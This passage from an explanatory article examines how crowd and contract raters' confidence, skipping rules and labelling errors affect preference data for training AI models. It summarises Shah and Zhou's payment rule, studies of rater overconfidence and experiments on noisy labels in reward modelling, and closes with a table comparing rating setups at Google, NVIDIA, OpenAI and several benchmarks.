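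The employer chooses a threshold T, the confidence below which it would rather have no answer, and hides a few gold questions among the rest. Each worker's bonus starts at a fixed amount, which the employer multiplies by

- 1/T for each gold question she answers correctly
- 1 for each gold question she skips
- 0 for each gold question she gets wrong

If a worker believes that her answer is right with probability p, answering a gold question multiplies her expected bonus by

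p × 1/T + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

This is greater than 1 only if p is greater than T, so she should answer when her confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below. She doesn't know which questions are gold, so she has to treat every question this way.

With T = 0.75, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3. If the maximum is $1 and there are three gold questions, the bonus starts at 42 cents and rises to 56 cents, 75 cents and then $1. Answering raises a rater's expected bonus by 13% if she is 85% confident, and lowers it by 27% if she is 55% confident. Suppose she is 85% confident on two gold questions in her field and 55% confident on a third outside it. If she answers the first two and skips the third, her expected bonus is 0.85² × 75 = 54 cents. If she also guesses on the third, it is 0.85² × 0.55 × 100 = 40 cents.

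The confidence threshold for skipping has to suit the task. In a pairwise comparison, even a rater who knows nothing is 50% confident in her choice, so with a threshold of 50% she would never have a reason to skip.

Shah and Zhou also prove that theirs is the only rule that works under a mild condition they call "no free lunch": a worker who gets every gold question she attempts wrong receives no bonus. The proof begins with a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must earn the same on average whether she answers or skips:

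T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if she skips

If a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips the others, the condition makes her bonus zero. If she answers one of the skipped questions instead, the left side of the equation must also equal zero. Since pay can't be negative, she gets nothing whether that extra answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step shows that a single wrong answer must reduce the bonus to zero, however well she does on the rest. With zero pay for a wrong answer, the equation reduces to pay if right = (pay if she skips)/T, which gives the multiplier.

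The multiplying rule also discourages random guessing. Someone who tosses a coin on three gold questions with two options each can expect an eighth of the maximum bonus, compared with half under a simpler rule that adds up separate rewards for each question.

This bonus scheme is harsh on honest raters, though. Someone who is right 85% of the time has only a 20% chance of keeping her bonus after ten gold questions. That may be acceptable for a few extra cents, but hardly for a contract rater's wages. An expert would also lose her entire bonus if she answered a gold question correctly but its official answer was wrong.

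A gentler version lets workers say how sure they are. In one task, Shah and Zhou multiplied the bonus by 1.5 for a correct answer with high confidence and by 1.4 for one with moderate confidence. A wrong answer removed the bonus if the worker had claimed high confidence and halved it if the worker had claimed moderate confidence. With these numbers, a worker earns the most on average by skipping below 56% confidence, claiming moderate confidence between 56% and 83%, and claiming high confidence above 83%. The raters in the invented example would skip outside their field, at 55%, and claim high confidence inside it, at 85%.

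Shah and Zhou tested both versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, between June and October 2013. They ran nine experiments, with tasks that included recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurry text. In each experiment, 35 workers were paid a fixed amount per correct gold answer and could not skip, 35 worked under the skipping rule, and 35 could state their confidence. All also received a small guaranteed payment.

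Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. Skipping leaves fewer votes to combine, but when Shah and Zhou took majority votes of 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice experiments, the skipping rule still produced fewer wrong labels in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

The researchers call these results preliminary. The experiments changed both the payment and the available options, so they don't show how much an option to skip would help by itself. People can also usually tell whether they recognize a dog breed, but raters may not be able to tell whether they know enough to grade an answer about a heart drug.

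### Whether raters know what they don't know

Shah and Zhou assume, as an idealization, that workers know exactly how confident they should be. Other crowdsourcing models make similar assumptions. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017) assumes that workers honestly report their confidence and skip questions they are unsure about. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) also assumes that workers are honest, and it pays them the same for "unsure" as for a label. Equal pay removes the penalty for admitting they don't know an answer, but it doesn't help workers who wrongly think they know it.

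*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reviews evidence that most people overestimate their abilities, and that unskilled people often lack the skill they would need to notice their mistakes. This is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, and the review cites a study that found it among online crowd workers. It also cites evidence that training people in the task greatly reduces the effect.

In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues asked 154 crowd workers whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, and compared their answers with those of expert assessors. After each judgement, the workers rated their confidence, the difficulty of the judgement and their knowledge of the topic from 1 to 4. The researchers removed the work of people who had nearly failed a vocabulary test, leaving 1,276 judgements. The table shows how many of these matched the expert's.

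| Worker's rating | Confidence | Difficulty | Knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 48% | 81% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 69% | 64% | 71% |
| 4 (highest) | 73% | 58% | 60% |

Confidence and difficulty predicted accuracy fairly well, but self-reported knowledge didn't. The workers who claimed to know the most about a topic were the least accurate. Samimi and colleagues suggest that incompetent workers may overestimate their knowledge, or that knowledgeable workers may be more opinionated and so disagree with the expert more often. The second explanation is plausible, because even expert assessors agree with one another on only 70% to 80% of such judgements.

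Google's old and new rules for Gemini both rely on raters to judge their own knowledge. If Samimi and colleagues' results carry over to chatbot answers, Google would learn more by asking raters how confident they are or how difficult the judgement was.

Their counts also show what a skipping rule might have achieved. Overall, 69% of the judgements matched the expert's.

| Judgements removed | Share removed | Accuracy of the rest |
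|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| Lowest knowledge of the topic | 16% | 70% |
| Highest difficulty | 7% | 70% |
| Two lowest levels of confidence | 17% | 71% |
| All except the easiest | 73% | 81% |

Skipping the judgements that workers doubted would have helped only a little. Of the 393 judgements that didn't match the expert's, 303 came from workers who had chosen one of the two higher confidence levels. A large improvement would have required discarding almost three-quarters of the data.

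The workers could also answer "Don't know", but did so in only about 3% of cases, while almost a third of all judgements did not match the expert's. They may have thought they knew the answer, or had little reason to admit that they didn't. Shah and Zhou's payment rule could help only with the second problem.

The vocabulary test predicted accuracy better than self-reported knowledge did. Among the workers who passed the filter, those who got at least nine of the ten words right matched the expert 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. A vendor could similarly test raters with a few gold questions in each field instead of asking them what they know.

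In the invented example, suppose raters recognize only half of the 200 prompts that are outside their field. Skipping without reassignment then gives 735 right labels out of 900, or 82%, and labels on the 100 unrecognized prompts are still 55% accurate. With reassignment, overall accuracy is also 82%, instead of 85%. Both rules still give higher overall accuracy than forced rating, but by three points instead of six.

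Weighting votes by confidence can backfire for the same reason. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) describes a mathematical model in which workers misjudge themselves and weighted voting makes more errors than a plain majority vote. A common formula gives a vote the weight ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the rater's stated confidence. With this formula, one overconfident rater who claims 95% can outvote three careful raters who each claim 70%.

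### What wrong labels do to a trained model

The harm from a wrong label also depends on how strongly training responds to it. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this by adding errors to preference labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a large model to score answers and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained a smaller language model on comparisons in which a chosen share of the labels contradicted those scores. They measured how often the smaller model's answers beat the ones it gave before this training, both in summarizing Reddit posts and in holding a helpful dialogue.

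| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the share of comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10 more points of wrong labels cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | 10 more points of wrong labels could cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | The trained model still won more than half |
| 50% | It won less than half, so training did harm |

In the invented example, forced rating makes 21% of all labels wrong, a level at which damage grows slowly as errors increase. But 45% of the labels on the 200 out-of-field prompts are wrong, and at that level damage grows fast. If a chatbot's medical answers depend mainly on labels for medical prompts, forced rating could seriously harm those answers while barely changing its average performance across subjects. Gao and colleagues didn't test errors concentrated in one subject.

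The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section points the same way. If raters choose the better answer with probability p, a reward model with enough data learns a score difference of

ln(p/(1 − p))

The difference is 1.73 when p is 85% and 0.20 when p is 55%, so at 55% the reward model still scores the better answer higher, but only slightly. On prompts where the raters' shared liking for tidy answers lowers p to 30%, the difference is −0.85, and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

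Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error and found that they did similar harm at the same error rate. In the first, labels were wrong at random. In the second, they were more likely to be wrong when the two answers were close in quality. In the third, the errors came from an imprecise estimate of quality. None of these errors favored a particular style, so the result doesn't rule out that a shared preference for tidy answers would do more harm.

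Filtering out doubtful comparisons helped with the second and third kinds of error, even when it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with purely random errors, because those were equally common in clear and doubtful cases. Gao and colleagues identified doubtful comparisons using the same scores that defined the truth. A company wouldn't have those scores, so its filter would probably work less well.

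Experiments from 2026 give mixed results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on an earlier NVIDIA dataset after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Its accuracy on the RewardBench test was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all of them. About half of random labels are right by chance, so when half the labels are random, only about a quarter are wrong. The results therefore fit Gao and colleagues' finding that moderate error does limited harm.

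The reward model also performed well when the errors were systematic shifts, which apparently moved the graded labels along the scale, as when a rater overstates every difference between answers. This habit is much less harmful than preferring the wrong answer, because the better answer can still get the higher rating.

Errors in known answers seem to do more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines training on mathematics problems where a program checks the model's result against a stored answer. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong stored answers rose, with a measurable loss at 20% to 30%. The researchers found no safe level of error, and existing improvements to the training method didn't solve the problem. Mistakes by specialists who write these answers therefore matter, even though no contract rater is involved.

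Much of this research still tests on errors that are easier to handle than those out-of-field raters make. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard test as swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. A cardiology question and a request for a birthday poem are then equally likely to get a wrong label.

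In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead let the chance of error vary by prompt. They also ran five public datasets through a program that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one dataset, 3.6% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer, and 39% and 48% in two others. These figures are weak evidence of true error rates, because such a program looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest and would probably miss an error that nearly all raters share.

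Pan and colleagues propose a training method that leaves out labels contradicting those on similar material. It beat existing methods on several benchmarks, but like NVIDIA's filtering, it could discard the label of the one cardiologist among many untrained raters.

Expert labels could correct this if the company knows which labels came from experts. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes training on a large set of unreliable labels and a few clean ones, and describes learning accurately from this mixture as an open challenge. A company could get the clean labels by sending specialists a sample of the prompts that raters skipped and some that raters didn't recognize as difficult.

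None of these experiments compares a model trained on out-of-field ratings with one trained on specialists' ratings of the same prompts. That comparison would most directly test the 2024 rule, and a company with both kinds of rater could run it.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. The highest possible accuracies are calculated from how often two graders agreed, as the previous section explains, and the true accuracies may be much lower.

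| Case | Who rates | What they judge | Can they skip? | What is known of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Contract raters with minimal training | Helpfulness and misleading claims, after a quick search at most | Not reported | No published figure |
| Gemini until December 2024 | Contract raters, some with advanced degrees | Factuality, sources, style and more | Required without "critical expertise" | No published figure |
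| Gemini under the 2024 rule | The same workforce | The parts they understand, with a note | Only if content is missing or needs special consent | No published figure |
| NVIDIA's dataset | Raters with relevant degrees for science and mathematics | Five rating dimensions and a pairwise comparison | Required for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice | High agreement after filtering, accuracy not measured |
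| OpenAI's Project Lily | Contractors, match to subject unknown | Intent, style and reportedly only obvious mistakes | They must escalate safety concerns and personal data | No published figure |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Reviewers with graduate degrees in their field | Difficulty, form and whether the answer is plausible | They choose questions and can mark "Unsure" | Experts dispute about 18% of official answers in biology, chemistry and health |
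| GDPval | Professionals from the same occupation | The better piece of work | They can call a tie | At most 85% |
| SciArena | Researchers, usually on their own questions | The better answer | They can vote for a tie or "both bad" | At most 91% |
| HealthBench | Physicians, loosely matched at best | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Not reported | At most 89% |
| Samimi and colleagues | Crowd workers | Whether a web page is relevant | They can answer "Don't know" | 69% match with an expert |
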